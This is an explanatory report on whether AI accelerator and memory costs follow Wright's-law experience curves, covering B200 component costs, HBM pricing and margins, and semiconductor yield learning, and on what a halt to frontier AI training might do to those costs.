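# Learning Curves in AI Accelerator and Memory Costs, and What a Halt Would Do to Them

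## Experience curves and the parts of an AI accelerator

An experience curve describes how the unit cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative volume doubles. Cumulative volume is the total number of units made since production began. The relation is also called Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright, who published it in 1936. Researchers have since fitted it to ships, machine tools, speciality chemicals and semiconductors.

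AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, are now a mass product. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. If accelerators get cheaper because factories gain experience making them, then a policy that cuts the number of chips made also slows the fall in cost. A halt could be such a policy. In this report, a halt is an agreed or imposed stop to the training of frontier AI models (the most capable of their day), whether or not it also limits chip production.

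Two questions remain. The first is how much of the past fall in cost came from manufacturing volume, and how much from design, research and new production processes that might have arrived anyway. The second is what would happen to unit costs if a halt did reduce volume. The fall was in the cost of computation, and it happened even though chips became more expensive. Nvidia's flagship chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 and its 2022 successor for $34,000, by Epoch AI's figures, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

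### Wright's law

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane inspired him. He plotted the cost of each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence and got a curve that dropped steeply and then flattened. The curve became a straight line on logarithmic scales. He had little data, with fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

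Wright gave several reasons for the decline. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes disrupted them. The factory spread machine set-up time over more aeroplanes, and better tooling let it employ less skilled labour. Greater proficiency is learning in the ordinary sense, while spreading set-up time is closer to economies of scale. Mishina points out that the list corresponds almost perfectly to the reasons Adam Smith gave for the productivity of a pin factory. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The idea had also figured in military procurement for at least a decade before he published.

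His conjecture was also narrow. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer restate it, it concerned a given model of aeroplane made in a given plant. Later readers applied it to whole industries, often took it to be causal, and used it to justify public support for young technologies.

In modern notation the law is

c = c₀ · Z^(−α)

where c is the unit cost, Z the cumulative volume, c₀ the cost of the first unit and α the experience exponent. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−α).

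The classic learning rate for aircraft assembly is 20% per doubling of output. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the example of a fourth plane that took 80% as much direct labour as the second, and an eighth that took 80% as much as the fourth. Engineers call this an 80% curve, after the share of labour that remains after each doubling, but the name is easy to misread as a learning rate of 80%.

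A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of about 0.32. Suppose the first unit of a product costs $1,000. Ten doublings bring cumulative volume to 1,024 units, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.107, so the 1,024th unit costs about $107, or 11% of the original. Halving the cost takes just over three doublings, so cumulative volume must grow to between eight and nine times its current level. The first doubling takes only one more unit, but an industry that has shipped 20 million chips must ship another 20 million to cut the unit cost by the next 20%.

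Learning rates vary so much between products that a rate measured for aircraft is a poor guide to the cost of memory chips. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of measured rates lay between 5% and 40%. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a product at the bottom of that range still costs 60% of what it did at the start, while one at the top costs 0.6%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have learning rates near zero and show no significant long-run decline in cost.

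"Cost" can also mean either the average cost of all units so far or the cost of the latest one. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guidance on cost estimates, associates Wright with the version that uses the average. In its example of a 90% curve, the first 10 units average $100, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Units 11 to 20 must therefore average $80, and units 21 to 40 must average $72, which is again 90% of the previous figure. The two versions end up with the same learning rate but different cost levels, so comparing an average from one study with a latest-unit cost from another will give a wrong answer.

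Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber shows how large the learning effect can be, and that price can fall much less than labour hours. Boeing built the B-17 in one Seattle plant, with the basic design frozen from late 1941. Mishina found that direct labour per airframe fell 89%, from an average of 142,837 hours for the five aeroplanes delivered in September 1941 to 15,316 hours by August 1944. The conventional regression gives a learning rate of 27.9%, though Mishina reports this figure largely to argue that the method is biased. Over the production run, the price the government paid per aeroplane fell only 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. Materials make up most of an aeroplane's total cost, and assembly-line experience does little to reduce the price of aluminium.

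From here on, unit cost means what the maker spends to produce one working unit, excluding design costs and profit. Price is what the buyer pays, including the seller's margin. It rises in shortages and falls in gluts.

### Cost by volume and cost by the calendar

Moore's law, the better-known rule about chips, originally described the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubling about every two years. Researchers have since generalised it to say that cost falls exponentially with time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) compares this version with Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of cumulative production.

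The two are compatible as long as output grows exponentially, because cumulative volume then doubles at regular intervals and a fixed percentage cost reduction per doubling becomes a fixed percentage reduction per year. They also forecast about equally well in the tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs when production stops growing. A factory that makes 1,000 units a month and never expands doubles its cumulative output after the second month, then again after the fourth, eighth, sixteenth and thirty-second. Under Wright's law, its costs keep falling, but each doubling, and the cost reduction that comes with it, takes twice as long as the one before. If the factory closes, the decline ends. Under Moore's law, read literally, costs fall with time regardless of output, so the closure makes no difference.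 A halt that cut chip production would test which law is more accurate.

### What is in the package

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators, and nearly all of them rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make the silicon. TSMC patterns many copies of a design onto a 12-inch disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into separate dies. The logic die does the computing.

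High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits beside the logic die. It is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies with vertical connections running through it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks and ship them to TSMC, which mounts them next to the logic on a common base in a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the base carries short, dense wiring between the two, and that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. A circuit board and power-delivery parts complete the module.

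Nvidia does not publish the costs of these parts. The most detailed public estimate is for its B200, a chip with two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the figures below, except for the last row, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
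|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Board, power delivery, assembly | about $500 | 8% |

The computing silicon, the part that gives the product its name, costs less than a third as much as the memory next to it.

Epoch AI built the estimate from public reporting, analysts' figures, teardowns and company disclosures. Few of the inputs are known exactly, so it gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every input at random, adds up the cost, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of totals. For memory, Epoch assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with $15 most likely. At $15 per gigabyte, 192 gigabytes cost $2,880.

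The cost of the logic dies depends mainly on yield, the share of units started that work when finished. Epoch assumed a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. A cost of $900 for a pair of dies implies about 38 good dies per wafer, or about 63 started at a 60% yield. Because the wafer costs the same however many dies work, the pair would cost about $1,350 at a 40% yield and about $770 at 70%.

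Packaging costs are harder to estimate, because neither TSMC nor Nvidia discloses a price. Epoch started from the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from advanced packaging, took the portion likely to be CoWoS, then the portion likely to be Nvidia's, and divided the result by 4.5 to 5.0 million chips. Nvidia's portion is the weakest part of the estimate, because public reports cover its share of CoWoS capacity but not its share of CoWoS revenue. Epoch therefore assumed that Nvidia's packages cost between the average and 30% above it.

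The $1,000 for failed packages is the least certain line in the table. When a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside can't be recovered, so Epoch divided their combined cost by the packaging yield, which it put between 65% and 95%. The published range for this loss is $420 to $1,700. With $3,800 of silicon and memory in each package, that range corresponds to yields of about 90% and 69%. Experience on the production line might be expected to raise the yield, which would reduce the loss.

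Epoch estimates the total production cost of a B200 at $5,700 to $7,300, according to *Nvidia B200 costs $6,400 to produce* on the news site gentic.news. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated about $6,000 for the B200 and $3,100 for the older H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. The agreement makes the B200 estimates somewhat more credible, though outside analysts tend to rely on the same few leaks and disclosures.

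All of these figures are well below the selling price. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's margin on the chip alone at around 80% at the reported price of $30,000 to $40,000, though it is probably lower in practice because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside servers and racks. The figures also exclude design costs. Nvidia's chief executive put spending on the company's modern chip architectures at more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over 4.5 to 5.0 million chips, that would be at least $2,000 each, and the amount per chip would fall as Nvidia sold more, even without any learning.

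A subtler problem is that Nvidia's cost is made up of other firms' prices. The $2,900 Nvidia pays for memory includes the memory makers' profit, and what it pays TSMC for wafers and packaging likewise includes TSMC's profit. Strictly, an experience curve tracks production cost, such as what SK Hynix spends to make a stack. In a shortage, prices can rise even as production costs fall. For example, TrendForce reports that the brokerage Bernstein forecasts a price of $53 per gigabyte by 2027 for HBM4, the next generation of the memory.

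### Generations and shifting shares

Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has succeeded the B200. By the start of December 2026, it was shipping at more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 accelerators with eight HBM4 stacks each, according to the Korean news story *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Such turnover complicates the use of Wright's law, because part of the experience gained on one generation may not carry over to the next. A generation here means one product or process version that starts with low yields of its own.

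TSMC's older packaging process, CoWoS-S, has reached yields of 95% to 99%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The B200 needed a newer process, CoWoS-L, which joins the dies through small silicon bridges. Its yields were lower at first, but a change to one of the production masks resolved the problem by late 2024. Yields improved further through 2025, though Epoch still models them below those of CoWoS-S. It is hard to say whether production volume drove the recovery. The mask change accounted for much of it, but engineers may have found the fault only because the line was running.

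The mix of costs is also changing. In May 2026 Epoch AI extended the analysis to accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. The ranges here are the widest it gives, calculated by setting one component's cost at one extreme and all the others at the opposite extreme.

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| Packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
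| Logic | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The rise in memory's share seems well supported, because its ranges for the two dates do not overlap when only the cost of memory varies. The decline in packaging's share is less certain, since its ranges overlap heavily under either method. A component's share can also fall while spending on it rises, because total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

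Designers have put more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. The cost of the memory in an accelerator can therefore rise while the cost of a gigabyte falls, so memory's growing share does not show that memory makers failed to learn, either.

The components also differ in how much of their volume comes from AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers took about 90% of the world's HBM by value and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Phones, PCs and networking equipment keep the logic lines busy. If accelerator orders stopped, TSMC would lose perhaps a tenth of its advanced logic volume, while the HBM and CoWoS lines would lose nearly all of theirs. Memory and packaging together make up over three quarters of an accelerator's cost.

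## What is counted as output, and why price is not cost

A learning rate depends on how the analyst measures output and cost. For accelerators, output can mean chips, wafers, gigabytes of memory, transistors or operations per second, and the cost figure may be a unit cost or a price. Two analysts with the same shipment records can therefore get very different learning rates without either making a mistake.

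### Chips, gigabytes and operations per second

Suppose chipmakers have made 10 million accelerators and then make 10 million of a new design. Each new chip does three times as many operations per second and costs one and a half times as much to make, so the cost per operation halves. The cumulative number of chips doubles once, to 20 million. If the old chips count as 10 million units of computing speed, the new ones add 30 million, so cumulative speed doubles twice, to 40 million.

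| Output counted | Cost measured | Doublings of output | Change in cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Per chip | 1 | +50% | −50% |
| Chips | Per operation | 1 | −50% | 50% |
| Operations per second | Per operation | 2 | −50% | 29% |

In general, if cost halves h times while cumulative output doubles d times, the learning rate is

1 − 2^(−h/d)

When cost halves over two doublings, it falls by 1 − 2^(−1/2), or 29%, per doubling. Every row of the table correctly describes the same history, but a rate from one row can't be applied to volumes from another. A forecaster who applied the 50% rate to the two doublings of computing speed would predict that cost falls by three quarters, when it actually fell by half.

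Memory has a milder version of this problem. Nvidia has been considering 8-layer memory stacks for its Rubin Ultra accelerator instead of the 12-layer ones it first planned, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). An 8-layer stack holds two thirds as much data but still needs a base die, the bottom layer that handles signals. 박 (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* that its price per gigabyte is therefore likely to be 10% to 20% higher. If Nvidia made the switch, the price of a stack would fall by 20% to 27% while the price of a gigabyte rose, and neither change would come from production experience.

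A halt would reduce the number of wafers, dies and stacks that factories process. These are the units to count when estimating the effect of experience, because manufacturers get no extra practice from making a die that does twice as many operations.

Estimates of the learning rate for transistors can differ widely. *The industrial explosion*, a forum post about how quickly robot factories might multiply, has a table of how many times production must double to halve the cost in various sectors. It gives 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, so cost would halve five times per doubling, a learning rate of 97%. One commenter objected that transistors and integrated circuits typically get 20% to 30% cheaper per doubling, and that their cost falls so quickly because their cumulative number doubles so often. The commenter got that range from an AI model, which is weak support. But the post's own table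 gives 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, or learning rates of 24% to 50%, much closer to the commenter's range than to 97%.

The 97% can't describe transistor output. If the cost of a transistor halves every two years, and each halving takes 0.2 doublings of cumulative production, then cumulative production doubles only once a decade, or grows about 7% a year. The number of transistors on a single chip grew much faster than that. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), the economics paper the post cites for the figure, measured research effort, which did grow at roughly 7% a year. The 0.2 is most likely the growth rate of research effort divided by that of transistors per chip, with the research effort then labelled as production in the post.

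### One product or a succession of products

A within-generation curve, such as Boeing's labour curve for the B-17, tracks a single product with a fixed design. A cross-generation curve covers successive products, so it also reflects design changes between them.

HBM shows how these changes can push cost in either direction. TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) puts the price premium at launch at about 20% for HBM3E and above 30% for HBM4. HBM4 has a larger die and 2,048 data connections instead of 1,024, and some makers have moved its base die to a logic process. A curve of dollars per gigabyte across generations would therefore rise at each launch, even if every generation got steadily cheaper to make after production began.

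The step disappears if the analyst counts bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data. HBM4 can deliver twice as much data per second as its predecessor at the same signalling speed. Twice the bandwidth for 1.3 times the price means 35% less per unit of bandwidth. That saving is present in the first HBM4 stack, before the factory has any practice making them.

### ARK Invest's accelerator curve

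In 2022 the American fund manager ARK Invest applied Wright's law to AI accelerators across five generations of Nvidia chips. It scored each chip in "relative compute units", with the K80 of 2014 as one unit. It calculated cost as an estimated purchase price plus three years of power, cooling and other overhead.

| Chip | Release | Relative compute units | Estimated price | Total cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
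| K80 | 2014 | 1 | $5,000 | $11,408 |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | $10,500 | $5,280 |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | $12,000 | $1,601 |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | $15,000 | $620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | $19,500 | $59 |

ARK then estimated how many compute units Nvidia had produced. It found that the total cost per unit fell 37.5% each time the cumulative number produced doubled, equivalent to 48% a year.

The estimated price of a chip almost quadrupled, so the entire fall in price per compute unit comes from the 587-fold rise in compute units per chip. Most of the reasons ARK lists for that rise are design and process changes: finer manufacturing processes, special circuits for multiplying matrices, more memory and faster links between chips. Part of the gain comes from lower precision, since the K80's peak speed is for 32-bit numbers and the H100's is for 8-bit numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. A better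 design counts twice on this curve, because it lowers the cost per unit and also adds to the cumulative number of units.

Suppose Nvidia had made the same number of each of the five chips. Cumulative output would have grown from one batch to five when counted in chips (2.3 doublings), and from 1 to 641 when counted in compute units (the sum of the third column, or 9.3 doublings). Total cost per unit fell about 193-fold, which is 7.6 halvings. ARK's method would then have produced a learning rate of 43%, higher than the rate it reported, even though production never grew. Counting chips instead would have given 90%.

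The result also depends heavily on one chip. ARK rates the H100 at 15 times the A100, although the peak speeds it lists rose only about sixfold. Without the H100, the decline is 38% a year instead of 48%. More than half of the K80's total cost is power and overhead, which experience in a chip factory does not affect.

ARK sells investment funds built around new technologies, so it has a commercial interest in steep curves, and the same article forecasts $1.7 trillion of AI hardware revenue by 2030. That is a reason to check its inputs, but doing so is hard because Nvidia does not publish its prices, and *The industrial explosion* notes that ARK's similar estimate for robots comes without raw data. The curve might still forecast the cost of computing fairly well as long as better designs and growing volumes arrive together. But a halt might stop only one of these, and we can't tell from ARK's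 curve which one caused the fall.

### Price and cost in high-bandwidth memory

Makers rarely disclose what a product costs them, so most experience curves use price. If m is the seller's margin as a share of the price, then

price = cost / (1 − m)

A price curve has the same slope as the cost curve only if m stays constant.

Press reports quote HBM prices by the stack, the gigabit or the gigabyte. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, and a 12-layer stack of HBM3E or HBM4 holds 36 gigabytes, so all the prices can be converted to the same unit. Reports of what suppliers charge or ask come from Asia Business Daily, Parameter's *Samsung stock hits record high* and Moon (2026), in *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. The investment bank Cantor collected SK Hynix's prices at a trade show, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. Forecasts of market-wide average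 prices come from TrendForce, in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*, and from Goldman Sachs, in Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026). Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, compares the price of a single HBM4 stack in two successive years, crediting the Korea Economic Daily.

| Year of price | Product | Dollars per gigabyte | Source |
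|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | HBM3E, 12-layer | 8–14 | Asia Business Daily |
| 2026 | HBM3E, Samsung | 12 | Moon |
| 2026 | HBM4, SK Hynix to Nvidia | about 15 | Parameter |
| 2026 | HBM4, $600 stack | 17 | Hart |
| 2026 | HBM4, Samsung, under negotiation | 19 | Parameter |
| 2026 | All HBM, average | 14 | 권 |
| 2027 | All HBM, Goldman Sachs forecast | 17 | Money Today |
| 2027 | All HBM, TrendForce forecast | 31 | 권 |
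| 2027 | HBM3E, TrendForce forecast | 18–20 | 권 |
| 2027 | HBM4, SK Hynix, by buyer | 32–40 | 박 |
| 2027 | HBM4, $1,300 stack | 36 | Hart |
| 2027 | HBM4, Samsung, asking price | about 36–39 | Moon |

The 2026 figures are close to the $14 to $17 that Epoch AI assumed for the memory in Nvidia's B200. The forecasts for 2027 differ widely, with TrendForce's average almost twice Goldman's, but all are for an increase. The figure of $1,300 per stack is plausible because it is within the range that suppliers are reportedly charging or asking. Hart also gives a rise of 121% for HBM4, but this appears to be a mistake, because TrendForce forecast that figure for the average of all HBM.

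An average of that kind can rise simply because buyers move to a more expensive product. Moon reports that the brokerage KB Securities expects HBM4 to grow from about 40% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2026 to about 80% in 2027. HBM3E is a cleaner test because makers have already produced it in large volumes. Its price is still set to rise, from about $12 per gigabyte to between $18 and $20.

Output is also growing. Goldman Sachs expects demand for HBM to rise 76% in 2027. If cumulative volume grows at that rate, it doubles about 0.8 times in the year. A curve fitted to average prices would then show HBM prices rising 56% with each doubling under Goldman's price forecast, or 164% under TrendForce's. If these increases reflected costs, memory makers would be getting much less efficient as they gained experience, yet SK Hynix reports that its HBM4 yields are approaching those of HBM3E.

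Margins explain most of the contradiction. According to Parameter, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst estimated in February 2026 that Samsung would earn a 50% to 60% operating margin on an HBM4 stack priced at $700, which implies operating costs of $280 to $350. At a price of $1,300 and the same costs, the margin would be 73% to 78%. The price could therefore nearly double over the year even if costs fell by a fifth.

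Some of the increase does reflect higher costs. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who list HBM4's more expensive production among the causes, along with demand from Nvidia and long-term supply agreements. But a 30% premium over HBM3E at $12 per gigabyte would put HBM4 at about $16, and Samsung is asking more than twice that. Production cost also can't explain why, on Cantor's figures, SK Hynix charges Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 for the same generation of memory.

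### Shortage and glut

Much of the pressure on HBM prices comes from ordinary DRAM. Makers produce both from the same limited wafer capacity, so when ordinary DRAM becomes more profitable, they ask a higher price for HBM too. Ordinary DRAM prices have risen sharply. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, a mature product, went from $2.10 at the end of May 2025 to $20.00 a year later, according to the Korean business news site Edaily. The cost of making the chip is very unlikely to have risen as much.

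HBM prices lagged behind ordinary DRAM prices because suppliers and buyers agree on them once a year. S&P Global (2026) reported in January that analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit to rise 116% in 2026 for ordinary DRAM, but its HBM price to rise only about 8%. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E still sold for more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard memory, according to TrendForce (2025). *Global Memory Market to Reach 1,500 Trillion This Year* (Kim, 2026) reports, using data from the research firm Counterpoint, that by June 2026 a gigabit of server DRAM sold for more than a gigabit of HBM.

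Relative production costs can't have moved that far. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by the memory consultant Webb, puts the cost of HBM3 at 3.5 to 4 times that of DDR5, when it sold for about six times as much. TrendForce's *Advancement to HBM4 Will Entail Higher Costs* estimates that HBM4 costs three to four times as much as traditional DRAM. Both are outside estimates, but even a large error in them would not make HBM cheaper to produce than traditional DRAM, though it sold for less during part of 2026.

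A softer market distorts prices in the opposite direction. When Nvidia opened talks in May 2025 on its 2026 HBM3E supply, buyers had more bargaining power than suppliers, and early prices were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). As late as October, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026 because three suppliers were competing and buyers held healthy inventories. An analyst who plotted that fall against rising output would have mistaken it for learning. By the end of December, Samsung and SK Hynix had instead raised their 2026 HBM3E contract prices by about 20%.

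Changes in profit margin can hide or exaggerate learning in a price curve. A product that costs $100 to make and sells for $125 has a margin of 20%. If cumulative output doubles and the cost falls to $90, the learning rate is 10%. But if a shortage has meanwhile raised the margin to 50%, the price is $180, 44% higher than before. If the margin instead starts at 50%, with a price of $200, and a glut cuts it to 20%, the price falls to $112.50 and the learning rate appears to be 44%. A severe glut can exaggerate learning even more, because makers that have already paid for their factories may sell below full cost for a while.

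These errors matter less in a long series. Moving between a 20% and a 50% margin changes the price by a factor of 1.6 at the same cost. If the true learning rate is 20%, that change could shift the estimate to between 16% and 24% over ten doublings of output, or to between 50% and minus 28% over a single doubling. The HBM prices in the table span about two years, fewer than two doublings at Goldman's growth rate, so they can't be used to estimate a learning rate for HBM. The longer record of ordinary DRAM is safer to use, and some studies of it also correct for margins.

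## How volume raises yield on logic dies

Researchers can study the effect of production experience on logic dies without relying on price records, because a higher yield directly lowers the cost of each working die.

Line yield is the share of wafers that reach the end of the production line. The rest are lost because they break or go through a wrong step. Die yield is the share of dies on the finished wafers that pass their tests. It depends heavily on die size, and accelerators use some of the largest dies in production.

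### From flaws to dollars

The simplest yield formula treats fatal flaws as if they landed on the wafer at random. Let D be the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre, and A the area of the die. The die then catches A·D flaws on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, gives the probability that it catches none:

Y = e^(−A·D)

Each logic die in Nvidia's B200 covers about 800 mm², or 8 cm². At the 60% yield that Epoch AI treats as most likely, A·D is 0.51 and the defect density is about 0.064 per cm². A 12-inch wafer would then have roughly 45 fatal defects, enough to ruin 25 of its 63 dies. At the same defect density, a 1 cm² phone chip would yield 94%.

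At a wafer price of $17,000, the earlier cost estimates for the B200's dies correspond to these defect densities and phone-chip yields.

| Yield of 800 mm² die | Defect density per cm² | Good dies per wafer | Cost per pair of good dies | Yield of 1 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.115 | 25 | $1,350 | 89% |
| 60% | 0.064 | 38 | $900 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.045 | 44 | $770 | 96% |

From the top row to the bottom, the cost of the accelerator's dies falls by 43%, while the cost of the phone chip falls by only 7%. Accelerators therefore gain far more than phones do when a factory reduces defects, even though most of the wafers the factory learns from are for other products.

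The wafer price affects the cost of the dies less than the yield does. In a later dataset, Epoch AI put wafers from TSMC's 5 nm family, which includes the B200's process, at $16,000 to $19,000. At a 60% yield, a pair of dies costs about $850 at the lower wafer price and just over $1,000 at the higher one.

### Clustered and systematic flaws

Real flaws tend to cluster. When several land on the same die, they ruin only that die and leave others intact. The Poisson formula therefore underestimates yield when dies are large or have more than one flaw on average, according to *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley.

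B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by letting the defect density vary from place to place. If it follows a triangular distribution between zero and twice its mean, the yield is

Y = [(1 − e^(−A·D)) / (A·D)]²

The negative binomial version adds a cluster parameter, k:

Y = (1 + A·D/k)^(−k)

A low k means that defects cluster strongly. At k = 5 the result is close to that of Murphy's model, and above 10 it is practically the same as Poisson. Adding k makes the model more flexible, but engineers can't work out its value from the yield alone and need data on the defects themselves.

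The choice of formula makes a modest difference for a die that already yields 60%. If the die is 800 mm², the Poisson formula implies a defect density of 0.064 flaws per cm², Murphy's implies 0.067, and the negative binomial with k = 1 implies 0.083. The choice matters much more early in the life of a process, when defects are more common. With 0.5 flaws per cm², the same die would yield 2% by the Poisson formula, 6% by Murphy's and 20% by the negative binomial with k = 1.

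All three formulas leave out systematic losses, which have a recognisable pattern in space or time. For instance, dies near the edge of the wafer often fail because machines control layer thickness less well there. Engineers can allow for such losses by multiplying a formula's result by the systematic yield, the share of dies that would survive if there were no random flaws.

In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed factories at five chipmakers. Systematic losses were larger than random ones for eight of the eleven devices whose losses they separated into the two types. For some of the analysis Leachman assumed that each type caused about half of the total loss. Applied to the B200, that assumption gives a systematic yield of 80%, a random yield of 75% and a defect density of only 0.036. The phone chip would yield 77% instead of 94% if it had the same systematic losses, so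 the 94% is best read as an upper estimate.

The survey covered processes that are now more than twenty years old, and the problem has grown since then. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes*, factories used to eliminate most systematic faults before volume production, but now many persist into early production. But some chips can repair themselves, so one flaw no longer always ruins a die. Designers have long built spare parts into memory for this purpose and are extending the technique to logic.

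### How engineers find a flaw

Defect density falls because engineers find and remove the causes of flaws, which the industry calls yield learning. All five companies in Leachman's survey used much the same routine. Machines scan a sample of wafers at several points along the line, so engineers can tell where a flaw first appeared. Electrical tests check small structures in the strips between dies, and a final test sorts working dies from failures.

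Engineers then plot the failures on a map of the wafer. A ring, a bad centre or a row of dead dies each suggests a different cause. The engineers look for a machine or recipe that the bad wafers have in common, and they physically examine some failed dies to confirm the diagnosis. They rank the causes by how many dies each one kills, then change a recipe, replace a part or alter a mask, the template that carries the circuit pattern. They check the next wafers to see whether the change worked.

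The manufacturer GlobalFoundries went through these steps with a 14 nm phone chip. Its engineers traced short circuits near the wafer's edge to a small building block of the design, in which two electrical contacts sat too close together. The fault ruined more than 5% of the dies at the edge. The engineers corrected the mask pattern to widen the gap, measured the new spacing and confirmed that edge yield had improved.

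Nvidia's mask change for Blackwell, the chip family that includes the B200, was a similar correction. Fortune (2024) reported that the company acknowledged the change in August 2024. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* quotes the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that customer samples had already shipped and that the production ramp would begin in the fourth fiscal quarter. Nvidia therefore used samples and trial production to find and fix a fault serious enough to affect its schedule, before it had made the chip in volume.

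Large faults also hide small ones. One company in the survey said, "We work on the problems that we can see." Leachman found that problems with transistors, which factories build first, dominated early yield loss. Many faults in the wiring above the transistors had been there from the start, but engineers noticed them only later.

### Volume, time and effort

More wafers make smaller faults visible. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new recipe has raised the yield of an 800 mm² die from 60% to 65%. They need about 750 dies from each recipe, or 12 wafers of each, before the difference is twice its standard error. To detect a rise from 60% to 61%, they need about 19,000 dies from each, or 300 wafers. An effect half as large takes four times as many wafers to detect. This alone would make yield rise quickly at first and then more slowly. (The calculation treats dies as independent, so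 clustering would increase the numbers.)

A large factory soon produces that many wafers. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) gives a soft estimate of about 90,000 wafer starts a month for TSMC's 2 nm process by the end of the year. If all of them carried dies of this size, the 600 wafers needed for the harder comparison would amount to five hours of production, or ten hours at half the volume. Either delay seems unimportant next to the time engineers need to find a cause and fix it.

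Volume should matter more for a fault that affects only one product, one machine or one part of the wafer, because few wafers then show it. Making a variety of chips also helps, because each new design puts different shapes on the wafer and may expose a weak pattern that earlier designs never used.

Some problems appear only at scale. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) found that leading memory makers could not fully reproduce manufacturing conditions in their development factories, because the difference in volume was too great. Some makers therefore moved new processes into production sooner, with less understanding of how they behaved.

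But other parts of the work depend on elapsed time. An engineer who changes an early step has to wait for wafers to pass through hundreds of later operations before learning whether the change helped, and running twice as many wafers does not shorten the wait. Leachman measured yield learning against time instead of output. The average yield loss fell by 4.4% a month on 350 nm processes, 4.0% on 250 nm and 6.5% on 180 nm. At 250 nm the companies' curves were so similar that the data could almost have come from a single factory. The sample mixed high-volume and moderate-volume devices, which hints that time mattered more than output, but there are no production figures for each device to test this.

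Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, and was not an incidental by-product of volume. Earlier research had mostly treated learning as an automatic result of accumulating output.

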